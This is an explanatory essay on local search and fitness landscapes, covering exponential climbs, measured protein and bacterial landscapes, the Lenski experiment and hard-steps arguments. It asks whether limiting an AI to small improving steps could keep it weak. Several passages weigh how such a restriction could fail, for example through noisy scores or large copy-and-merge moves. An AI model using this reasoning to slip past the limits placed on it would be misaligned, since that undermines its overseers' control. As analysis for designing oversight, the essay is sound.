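At every point on this climb, exactly one switch improves the score, so the search can follow only one route. With 120 choices, the climb takes 327,670 steps. With 448 choices, it takes about 7 × 10^17 steps, or 23 billion years at one step per second. Every eight additional choices double the number of steps.

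A method that doesn't have to climb can find the global peak of the same landscape with a few thousand calculations for 448 choices. It slides the window along the chain and records the best score so far for each of the 16 possible settings of the four choices in view. The climb is slow only because of the rule that each step must be a single switch and must improve the score. An AI under that rule could know exactly where the peak is and still be unable to reach it in time.

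The next table shows how quickly the worst-case climb gets longer as on/off choices interact more. The result for trees comes from *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019).

| How *n* choices interact | How long a climb can be |
|---|---|
| Not at all | at most *n* steps |
| In pairs that form a tree, without loops | at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps |
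| With pathwidth two | exponentially long for some searches, including strictly greedy ones |
| With pathwidth three | exponentially long for every search that only climbs, from some starts |

Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that at least one reasonably short path always exists at width two. The limit for trees holds only when each choice has two options. With three options per choice, Kaznatcheev and colleagues found exponentially long climbs even when each choice interacts only with its neighbours along a line. Extra options can open a way around an obstacle, but they can also make a climb much longer.

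### Which results rest on an assumption?

The proofs that climbs can be exponentially long construct a landscape and count the steps, so they would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for every problem in PLS. But they apply only to searches that follow the stated rule, such as changing one choice at a time and accepting only improvements.

The PLS-completeness result covers far more methods, but it depends on the unproved assumption that some problem in PLS has no polynomial-time algorithm. If that is true, no polynomial-time process of any kind can find a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2. That includes evolution with large populations, sexual reproduction and neutral drift, as well as an AI that plans ahead.

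In October 2026, AI systems refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. This doesn't affect the constructed climbs, which assume nothing about computing time. It also doesn't affect the PLS result, because the new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial and, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity explains, does not carry over to hard problems in general. Still, the refutation is a reason to put more weight on the constructed climbs. In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two more assumptions that researchers had long used to argue that problems were hard.

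### A limit on progress, or endless room for it?

A long climb could help keep an AI weak by limiting what it can reach in a given time with small steps. If inspecting each step takes an hour, a million steps take 114 years. Without inspections, the limit is much looser. A computer that made a billion steps per second would finish the 448-choice climb in 23 years. But the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of choices, so doubling the computer's speed would allow only eight more choices in the same time.

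The same mathematics also means that a population may never run out of improvements. Kaznatcheev argues that biologists should treat organisms as always having more room to adapt, rather than assume, as they often do, that a population soon reaches a local peak and stays there until its environment changes. This could help explain why some kinds of biological complexity seem to keep increasing. It also fits a laboratory experiment in which bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, although Kaznatcheev grants that they may have been hopping between peaks that were easy to reach. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, a summary of the 2019 work, links the argument to open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new adaptations. In this view, evolution keeps going because peaks are hard to reach.

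Both readings can be true of the same climb, and we can't tell from either how good the solution will be after a realistic number of steps. On a climb of 7 × 10^17 steps, the average step contributes less than two billionths of a billionth of the total gain. If the gains are spread evenly, a million steps achieve almost nothing. If the large gains come first, the search may achieve nearly everything early on and then spend billions of years on small gains. Kaznatcheev notes that gains in evolution experiments tend to shrink geometrically, which is closer to the second case, so the "more room to adapt" may be very small.

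A climb cannot go on forever if every step must achieve a minimum percentage gain. Suppose a score starts at 1 and cannot exceed 10^20. If every step has to raise it by at least 1%, as in the reading-group proposal, the search can take at most about 4,600 steps. On most very long climbs it would halt much earlier, at a solution with better neighbours but none at least 1% better. An observer could easily mistake that solution for a peak, even though the search could continue under a rule that accepted smaller gains.

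### How fragile are the worst cases?

The constructions need extremely precise scores. In the 448-choice landscape, some components of the score are above 10^19, yet many steps raise the total by a single point. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it could not reliably detect such a small gain.

*Smoothed analysis* measures how long an algorithm takes on average when an adversary picks the worst problem they can find and a little random noise is then added to each number in it. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning and scheduling, is fast in practice although it can take exponentially long on specially built problems.

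Matthias Englert, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking applied this to the travelling-salesman problem. They placed cities so that a search that exchanges two links at a time can take exponentially many steps. They also proved that the expected number of steps is polynomial if the cities' positions are slightly random. Because the total possible gain is limited, an extremely long climb must include long runs of steps that together gain almost nothing, and the randomness makes such runs very unlikely.

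Similar results hold for on/off choices that interact in pairs. The *maximum-cut problem*, for example, is to split *n* items into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Moving one item at a time can take exponentially long in the worst case. Michael Etscheid and Röglin proved in 2014 that with noisy weights, the expected number of steps grows at most roughly like *n*^(log *n*), only slightly faster than a polynomial. Omer Angel, Sébastien Bubeck, Yuval Peres and Fan Wei later proved a polynomial limit when every pair of items has a noisy link.

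These theorems are a good reason not to rely on exponentially long climbs to hold back an AI that works on problems with measured quantities, such as distances or costs. They are less relevant to problems with exact rules, such as code-breaking, where the scores have no independent noise. They also cover only the time to reach some local peak, which may be a poor one.

A search can also be slow for less delicate reasons. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues showed in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that on many landscapes a population takes exponentially long to find a genetic sequence with a new function, even if a broad slope leads up to it. The slope doesn't help a population that hasn't reached it. A random DNA sequence matches a given target at about a quarter of its positions. If fitness starts to rise only when half the positions match, then for a target 1,000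 letters long, only about one random sequence in 10^64 is on the slope. A little noise in the fitness values would not change that.

How often evolution meets either kind of obstacle is an empirical question. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from the exponential constructions. They note that nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature, let alone whether they are common, and that the models greatly simplify evolution.

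## How easy are real genetic landscapes to climb?

For most of the twentieth century, biologists could study fitness landscapes only through models like those in the last two sections. They can now measure small ones. A team picks a few positions in a gene, builds as many of the possible versions as it can, and scores each one in the laboratory. It then uses a computer to simulate thousands of climbs, in which each step leads to a version one mutation away.

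Testing hundreds of thousands of versions one at a time would take too long, so researchers usually test them together. One method is to grow bacteria carrying all the versions in the same flask and read their DNA before and after. Versions that help bacteria grow become more common.

### Five mutations in 120 orders

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied five mutations in an enzyme that protects bacteria from an important antibiotic (*Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, 2006). Together the mutations increase resistance about 100,000-fold, an average of tenfold per mutation. Each mutation is about the smallest edit a gene can undergo, and five are enough to produce a capability that is dangerous to patients.

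Five mutations can arise in 5! = 120 orders. Weinreich and colleagues measured all 32 combinations and found that resistance rises at every step in only 18 of these orders, because four of the five mutations fail to increase resistance in some combinations. Many of the 18 are also very unlikely. The team concluded that protein evolution might be largely repeatable, because so few routes are available.

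The number of open orders is better evidence of how predictable evolution's route is than of how likely a population is to finish it. The order of mutations isn't fixed in advance, so the chance of success is not 18 in 120. A population loses harmful mutations as they arise and keeps a helpful one when it appears, so it can finish even if only one order is open, as long as no local peak stops it on the way.

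### Ways around a blocked step

The 32 combinations allow only two options at each position, which leaves out most of the ways around an obstacle. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), Wu, Dai and colleagues allowed all 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) at four positions in a small antibody-binding protein, which makes 160,000 versions. They measured about 149,000, scoring each by how well it folded and bound to antibodies, and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

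They first looked at small pieces of this landscape with two options per position, as in the earlier experiment. In 29 of these pieces, the version with all four mutations was the only peak, and between 1 and 12 of the 24 possible orders of making the mutations led uphill all the way to it. To look for ways around blocked steps in the full landscape, they then sampled about 20,000 pairs of mutations that block each other (reciprocal sign epistasis). In more than 40% of the pairs, a climb could get past the block by first changing one of the two positions to some third amino acid. In fewer than 20%, it could get past by temporarily mutating another position.

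The landscape has 15 peaks that are better than the natural protein. Only 34% of versions have an uphill route to all 15 by direct paths, but 93% do when indirect paths are allowed. A strictly greedy climb ends on one of the 15 from 99% of starting points, even though the natural protein is already better than more than 97% of all versions.

The landscape has only 30 peaks, even though Wu and colleagues chose four positions that interact unusually strongly. Each version has 76 neighbours, so random scores would produce about 2,000 peaks. However, they counted any amino acid swap as a single step, and changing one letter of DNA allows only about a third of those swaps. When they repeated part of the analysis with this restriction, climbs could reach fewer versions, but indirect paths still helped substantially.

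### Many peaks, but most climbs succeed

The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks DHFR, an enzyme bacteria need. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) varied nine DNA letters in the *Escherichia coli* gene for this enzyme. They scored 99.7% of the 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions by how well the bacteria grew in a low dose of the drug.

They found 514 peaks, about as many as they would expect if the scores were random. Most (408) are worse than the natural enzyme, and only 74 are high. In a million simulated climbs, 76.5% reached a high peak, compared with the 14% expected if climbs ended on peaks at random. The successful climbs took fewer than six mutations on average, and the high peaks they reached give at least 100 times the natural enzyme's resistance. In a more realistic simulation, where several mutants could compete within a population,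 73.1% of populations reached a high peak.

One reason might be that the high peaks can be reached from more versions. A typical high peak has uphill routes from 69% of the versions on the map, while a typical low peak has them from only 28 versions, hardly more than its 27 immediate neighbours. But reachability can't be the whole explanation. The review by Srivastava and colleagues reports that on a large random landscape with four options per position, an average peak has uphill routes from about 53% of all versions, so a peak can be reachable from half the landscape even if few climbs end there.

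The number of short routes probably matters more. An average version in the DHFR landscape has about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only about two to low ones. Much of this difference comes from a single position, where the enzyme needs one of two similar amino acids to work well. Acquiring one of them was the first step in 78% of successful climbs, and most routes from there led to a high peak.

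The 76.5% also depends on where the climbs start. Papkou and colleagues left out almost half of all versions, mostly ones that do not work and have no working neighbour. If climbs also started from the excluded versions and always failed, the success rate would be about 40%. But most of the included versions do not work either, and these have only one neighbour on the map on average, so the first step is often forced. When the team ran 1,000 climbs from each of 1,000 starting points, 21% of the starting points never led to a high peak. A real population starts with a working enzyme, so it may do better than the simulated average.

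On this landscape, an observer could predict that bacteria would probably become resistant, but not which mutations would make them so. Climbs from the same starting point reached about 30 different high peaks on average, and only about a third of the climbs ended on the most common one. Weinreich and colleagues may therefore have concluded that evolution is repeatable largely because they studied so few options.

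### Landscapes where most climbs fail

Other measured landscapes are much harder to climb. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) examines three proteins, CRP, Fis and IHF, that control many genes by binding to short stretches of DNA. Varying eight letters of the proteins' binding sites gave 65,536 possible sites for each protein.

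To score the sites, they placed each one next to a gene that makes bacteria glow green. The better the protein binds to the site, the more it blocks the gene and the dimmer the bacteria are. A machine sorted the bacteria into 13 groups by brightness, and the team read the DNA in each group to identify the sites. They got reliable scores for 49% to 66% of the sites, depending on the protein.

The table compares these landscapes with the two above. A peak is "high" if it beats the natural version, except for DHFR, where it must do so by a wide margin.

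| Landscape | Versions on the map | Peaks | High peaks | Climbs that end on a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody-binding protein | 160,000 | 30 | 15 | 99% (strictly greedy) |
| DHFR with trimethoprim | 135,178 | 514 | 74 | 76.5% |
| Binding sites for CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 61 | 10% |
| Binding sites for Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 172 | 15% |
| Binding sites for IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 199 | 13% |

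To see how much of this was luck, Westmann and colleagues randomly shuffled the measured scores among the sites and repeated the climbs. The shuffled landscapes had about as many peaks as the real ones, but climbs on the real landscapes reached a high peak almost three times as often. So the real landscapes have some structure that helps a search.

Climbs that always took the largest improvement did slightly worse than climbs that were just more likely to take larger ones. In populations of 100 bacteria, which sometimes get off a low peak by chance, the success rate rose to around 20%.

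Missing data probably make these landscapes look harder to climb than they are. A site counts as a peak if it scores higher than all its *measured* neighbours, so a gap in the data can make an ordinary site count as a peak. With random scores and no gaps, one site in 25 would be a peak. In the shuffled CRP landscape, which has the same gaps as the real one, about one in 14 is. Comparing the real landscape with shuffled ones is fairer than using the raw 10%, because the gaps affect both.

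Local peaks would do little to limit a search even if each climb had only a 10% chance of success. If each climb started from a new random site, 22 climbs would have a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeating the climb from the same site is less useful, because for each of the three proteins, more than 70% of starting sites never led to a high peak in 1,000 attempts.

### Why random scores can still leave a way up

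Landscapes may be climbable partly because of how sequences produce molecules, whatever those molecules are good for. RNA, a close relative of DNA, is a string of letters that folds into a shape, and many different strings fold into the same shape. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, examined computer models of RNA folding, protein folding and how proteins assemble into larger complexes. They gave each shape a random score, and almost every shape still had a path to the best one along which the score never fell.

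Neutral networks explain much of this. Srivastava and colleagues found that a network that borders many other shapes is unlikely to be a peak.

Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, tested how much this depends on chemistry. RNA folds because certain letters stick to certain others. They modelled all ten possible rules for which letters stick together in a four-letter alphabet, using every string of 12 letters, and gave the resulting shapes random scores 200 times for each rule. Under the natural rule, more than 80% of climbs reached the best shape within 1,000 steps. Climbs succeeded much less often under some of the other rules. When the best shape covered about 1% of all sequences, around 60% of climbs found it under the natural rule and only about 10% under one alternative. Under that alternative, networks bordered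 fewer other shapes, so more of them were local peaks.

However, the target in these models is unusually large. The 17 million sequences fold into only about 36 shapes under the natural rule, and the best shape covers about 3% of sequences on average. Random picks would find a shape that common after about 33 tries. The 80% figure therefore shows that climbs rarely get trapped, but it is weak evidence that they can find something rare.

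### A path that exists but is rarely taken

In the insect-like biomorph model described earlier, paths to a chosen target usually exist when similar figures have similar scores. Yet Srivastava and colleagues report in their review that very few simulated populations reached the target. Each mutation can change a feature by only one unit, and most mutations lead to simple figures that many sequences produce. But for the RNA molecules that Greenbury and colleagues tested, populations generally did use such paths.

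Common shapes also tend to appear sooner. In another RNA simulation that the review describes, a population could reach two better shapes from where it started. The more common shape sometimes took over, even though the rarer one was fitter, because mutation produced the common one much sooner. A blind search can therefore miss the best option within its reach because it finds a smaller improvement first.

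The measure of peak height that Srivastava and colleagues propose takes these effects into account. They call it *navigational ruggedness* and define it as

*R* = 1 − Σ *p* × *h*,

where the sum covers all peaks, *p* is the chance that the search ends on a given peak, and *h* is that peak's score divided by the score of the global peak. *R* is zero if every search reaches the global peak.

In the eight-version example, the peaks AB (15 points) and BC (20 points) have heights of 0.75 and 1. From a random start, a strictly greedy search ends on each peak half the time, so *R* = 1 − (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.125. A search that chooses at random among the improving switches ends on AB two-thirds of the time, which gives an *R* of about 0.167. If both searches start with every feature off, the greedy search always ends on AB and does worse, with an *R* of 0.25 compared with 0.167. *R* therefore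 depends on the landscape, the search rule and the starting point, and someone would need to know all three for an AI as well.

*R* has three weaknesses. Adding 100 points to every score in the example would reduce the greedy search's *R* from 0.125 to about 0.02 without changing any climb, so comparing landscapes requires a common scale. *R* also assumes that searches end on peaks, so it does not cover climbs too long to finish. Finally, *R* is an average, so a small chance of reaching one exceptional peak may barely affect it. For a dangerous capability, the chance of crossing some threshold would be more informative.

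### How far do these results carry?

All these experiments cover tiny parts of much larger landscapes. The nine letters in the DHFR experiment belong to a gene of about 480 letters, which has more than 10^280 possible versions. Climbs within such small parts take only a few steps, so they can't show whether a longer climb would stall or go on for an impractically long time.

Success rates also do not scale up simply. Suppose a gene had ten separate regions that did not affect each other, and a climb had a 76.5% chance of reaching a high peak in each. It would succeed in all ten only about 7% of the time, although it would succeed in between seven and eight on average. If the regions interacted, the result could be better or worse, because additional positions can open new routes and create new traps.

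Each measurement also holds for only one environment. Papkou and colleagues note that only some of their high peaks protect against a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, so changing the drug would change the landscape. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews other cases where the same mutations are easy to combine under one kind of stress and hard to combine under another. Li and colleagues warn that such results are specific to the gene, host, environment and trait tested.

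A single score can also differ from what natural selection favors. Westmann and colleagues treated stronger binding as better, but many genes work equally well over a wide range of activity, and weak binding is sometimes an advantage. A version that scores well in the laboratory may harm the organism in ways the experiment didn't measure.

These results don't automatically apply to AI. In the DHFR experiment, chemistry determines which versions are one step apart, whereas an AI editing a program can change one character or rewrite a whole function, depending on the rules. Evolution has also shaped the landscapes it climbs. The genetic code tends to turn small mutations into small chemical changes, and Papkou and colleagues suggest that this helped connect the high peaks for DHFR, because the two amino acids that work best have similar codes. Programming languages don't limit the effect of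 a one-character mistake in this way, although an AI that understands the program may avoid making one.

The DHFR landscape shows that a greedy search can succeed despite hundreds of low peaks, while the binding sites show that real landscapes are not always easy to climb. Estimating success rates for AI would require data on which changes a particular AI proposes and how often they lead to further improvements, so neither the 10% nor the 76.5% success rate can be used as an estimate for AI.

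## What does biological evolution prove about small steps?

The genetic landscapes that biologists have measured cover only a few mutations, but evolution has been running for about four billion years. Its record is the best-known evidence against the idea that small steps keep a search weak. The argument is that evolution is a blind, greedy search with small steps, and it produced human intelligence, so small steps don't restrict a search to low capability.

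*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a more ambitious version of the argument, in which the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec claim that if evolution could produce intelligence, human engineers probably can too. A single success doesn't support a claim that strong. If evolution succeeded only through enormous luck, or with resources nobody else could match, then small steps can produce great capability but almost never will. Someone could accept that and still hope that small steps will keep an AI weak.

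So the argument depends on how small and greedy evolution's steps really were, what the search cost, and how lucky it was.

### An eye in 1,829 steps

The parts of an eye seem useless until they are all in place, and Charles Darwin granted that it was hard to imagine natural selection forming one. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated how long it might take.

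Their model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. The patch sinks into a pit, the pit's opening narrows, and a lens forms in the opening as the protein there becomes more concentrated. The score is the amount of spatial detail the eye can detect, calculated from optics. It rises throughout the sequence.

Nilsson and Pelger measured this path as 1,829 steps, each a 1% change to some length, width or protein density. Multiplied together, the steps come to 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. This is the combined change in all the parts, not the gain in sharpness.

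"A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve" converts steps into time with a standard formula from animal breeding, in which the change per generation is the product of three numbers. It assumes that half of the variation in a trait is inherited (0.5), that individuals typically differ from the average by 1% (0.01), and that selection is very weak (0.01), which gives a change of 0.005% (0.00005) per generation. Each 1% change then takes about 200 generations, and the whole eye takes about 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than half a million years. Even if the true rate were a hundred times slower, an eye would have had time to evolve since the first animals with eyes appeared.

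*The Evolution of Complex Organs* stresses that this work is a theoretical model, though people often call it a simulation. Nilsson and Pelger chose a path and calculated that it led uphill, without simulating animals that mutated or competed. Their result therefore shows that such a path exists, but not how often a population would find it. They also assumed that selection always favours sharper vision and that the light-sensitive cells already exist. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying the model's assumptions. Preliminary results support the original estimate, but the tool's developers note that the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry. An animal also needs nerves that can use the image.

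Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which is better evidence that evolution finds such paths. But these origins were not fully independent because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, all eyes use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had.

### Bacteria that are still improving

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with the same food, mainly a little glucose, where it grows back over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to compete against their descendants. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates in a shared flask.

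*Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that biologists might once have expected the populations to reach their best possible fitness after a few thousand generations. They didn't. Up to generation 50,000, average fitness fitted a power law,

fitness = (1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095,

where *t* is the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness is 1. This curve flattens but has no ceiling. A rival curve with a ceiling of about 1.7 fitted less well.

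*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both curves on 10,000 further generations, using more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the twelve populations. The standard test no longer worked for the other three. All nine populations had kept improving, and the average gains were larger than either curve predicted.

| Generations | Gain predicted with a ceiling | Gain predicted by the power law | Measured gain |
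|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The power law has no ceiling, but the growth it predicts is slow. Under it, about a third of the fitness gain by generation 60,000 came in the first 2,000 generations. Fitness would take about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, to reach twice the ancestor's level, and each tenfold increase in time raises fitness by only 24%. Lenski and colleagues note that even millions of generations from now, the predicted growth rates would be within the range that some bacteria can already achieve.

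The score is also narrow. *The stagnation paradox* points out that higher fitness here means beating the ancestor when both are in the same flask. It doesn't mean growing faster alone, and the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows separately. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competitions with a different measure of fitness. The long-term trend was the same, but the two measures gave different results for which population was fittest.

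### One population in twelve

The flasks also contain citrate, about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so for years this large food supply went unused. Shortly before generation 31,500, bacteria in one population began to use it weakly. By about generation 33,000 their descendants used it well, and the population grew several-fold. After about 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

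The ability to use citrate may have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations. To find out, Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, citrate users should have appeared equally often from every starting point. Blount found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and none among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, though still rarely, so at least one earlier mutation had made the ability easier to acquire.

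The bacteria first became able to use citrate when a stretch of DNA was duplicated. The duplication placed a gene for importing citrate, normally off when oxygen is present, next to a switch that is on in those conditions. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted a ready-made version of this change into bacteria from many points in the population's history, expecting it to be useful only in the later ones.

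The mutation that first let the bacteria use citrate seemed to raise fitness by about 1% in the ancestor, though the evidence for this is weak, and by about 2% in the bacteria where it arose. But it was harmful in 11 of the 23 evolved strains that Leon and colleagues tested in between, and in five of these it lowered fitness by more than 20%. They conclude that early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with more useful mutations. Some of those mutations then made the citrate mutation harmful, and later ones made it useful again. By that time the population was improving more slowly, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to acquire the mutations that made them strong.

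A strictly greedy search falls into the same kind of trap in the eight-version example. The bacteria eventually escaped theirs, but only after about 15 years. The delay also depended on which traits the conditions in the flasks favored. When other microbiologists made citrate the main food, *E. coli* evolved the ability to use it within about 100 generations.

Someone tracking only fitness would have had little warning. The decisive step raised fitness by about 2%, less than many earlier steps had, and its large effect on the population came about 1,500 generations later.

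### Were the steps really small?

The citrate duplication copied about 3,000 letters of DNA at once, making it thousands of times larger than a typical mutation, but its immediate benefit was tiny. Even larger mutations occur regularly in evolution.

Bacteria can take in complete genes from other species (*horizontal transfer*). Antibiotic resistance often spreads this way, and the recipient gains in one step a trait that may have taken the donor's ancestors many steps to evolve. Sex combines the genes of two parents, so a human child differs from either of them at millions of places in its DNA.

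The largest moves in evolution are mergers. According to the leading account, described in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), the complex cells that make up all animals and plants began when a bacterium started living inside another kind of single-celled organism and the two became one. Biologists call this *endosymbiosis*. The ancestors of plants similarly acquired the structures they use for photosynthesis by taking in another bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium only about 90 to 140 million years ago.

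In Fisher's geometric model, large random steps almost never help. Horizontal gene transfer and endosymbiosis are large steps that can work because what they add is far from random. A transferred gene already functioned in the donor, and an engulfed bacterium had already survived on its own. Long series of smaller steps had built and tested each part beforehand.

Evolution isn't strictly greedy either, since populations drift among equally fit genotypes and sometimes cross fitness valleys. Its record is therefore evidence for the power of small steps combined with copying, swapping and merging. Nobody knows whether single-letter genetic changes alone would have got as far. Limiting an AI to editing a few lines of a program at a time would rule out most copying, swapping and merging, but limiting only the gain per step would rule out none of it.

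### What did the search cost?

Evolution had enormous resources. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. They ask how much computing power it would take to repeat the part of evolution's search that involved nervous systems.

The estimate assumes that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, most of them in insects, and that a computer must replay a billion years of evolution in one year. The stated requirement is between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, although the listed inputs give a low end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. If computers had kept improving at the same rate, closing the gap would have taken between one and two centuries.

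This is an estimate of the computation evolution used, and producing intelligence may require far less. Evolution didn't select only for intelligence, and much of the computation went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought a better-designed search might reduce the total by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no good way to narrow this down. The large AI training runs of the mid-2020s used roughly 10^25 to 10^27 operations in total, at least 11 orders of magnitude fewer than the lowest estimate for evolution. But those systems learned largely from human writing, so they started from the results of evolution and human history instead of repeating the search.

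The evolution of humans from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees also took surprisingly few trials. That ancestor lived about 6 million years ago. If a generation took 20 years and there were never more than 10 million individuals alive before farming, then at most about 3 trillion individuals lived in that time. Blount tested more ancestral bacteria than that without finding one that could use citrate. The comparison is rough, because a human birth brings many more new mutations than a bacterial division. Still, it suggests that a large gain in capability doesn't always need more trials than a modest one.

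### Would we notice if it had been a fluke?

Shulman and Bostrom's main concern is an *observation selection effect*. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, anyone who can ask how likely this is lives on a planet where it happened. If that observation is certain in both cases, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. The *self-sampling assumption* is that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind. If that kind is "evolved intelligent beings", all of them find that evolution succeeded, so our existence is no evidence of how hard it was. The *self-indication assumption* adds that our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers, so this assumption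 multiplies the odds of easy evolution by roughly that factor, which is enough to overwhelm any ordinary evidence. The main objection to the assumption is that it overwhelms evidence too easily, since anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises another reply, Whitmire's argument about the origin of life. Whitmire argues that before life began, nothing set the Earth apart from other planets of its kind, so we should treat it as a typical example and take life's appearance here as evidence that life starts easily. This would be convincing if we had picked the Earth before knowing what would happen on it. But we are studying this planet because we evolved here, and it is hard to see how imagining an earlier point of view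 removes that selection effect.

A more promising approach is to look at events that our existence doesn't guarantee. In Lenski's experiment, researchers chose the twelve populations in advance, so they can count the eleven that never evolved the ability to use citrate as well as the one that did. We can also look at animals outside our own line. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from us. Humans could exist even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that small steps can lead from simple nervous systems to fairly capable brains without extraordinary luck.

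This evidence covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last steps could have been hard as well. Octopus brains may also work in a way that no series of small steps could extend much further.

### Hard steps

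In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the time evolution usually needs to produce beings like us should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that we exist because Earth was one of the rare planets where evolution happened to be fast enough.

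In Carter's model, the delay comes from a few *hard steps*, each of which is necessary for intelligence but would usually take longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets where intelligence evolves within the total time available, *T*, the share where it has evolved by time *t* is therefore about (*t*/*T*)^*n*.

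Newer estimates suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, so we arrived after about 80% of the available time. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have reached our stage this early. With 20 hard steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 about two in ten billion. So evolution may have been extremely lucky at a few points, with ordinary small steps in between, but it wasn't lucky at hundreds unless the estimate of the Earth's future is badly wrong. On successful planets, hard steps also tend to be spread throughout the period. If there were five and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that another hard step fell within the previous 6 million years is only about 0.5%.

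Shulman and Bostrom point out a kind of bad luck that this method can't detect. Suppose that on most planets, the first nervous system to evolve can't develop into a human-like brain but takes over before anything better appears. Those planets would be stuck on a local peak. The few successful planets would have the same history as ours, and their inhabitants couldn't tell from it how many others had failed.

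Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. They are thought improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But a step can look unique for other reasons. Earlier attempts may have died out without leaving fossils. The first success may have occupied the available space and prevented a second. Or life may have destroyed the conditions the step needed, as when photosynthesis added oxygen to the air and made it impossible for life to start again in the same way.

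Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival differently. If complex cells, animals and humans each needed conditions that the young Earth lacked, such as enough oxygen in the air, they could not have evolved until the planet changed. Carter's argument assumes that the timescales of biological evolution and the Sun are unrelated. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends this kind of assumption by comparing unrelated timescales, such as the Earth's year and the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive substances, and finds that only about 1% of them roughly match. This shows that unrelated timescales rarely match, but it doesn't show that evolution's pace is unrelated to the state of the planet, which is the point Mills and colleagues dispute.

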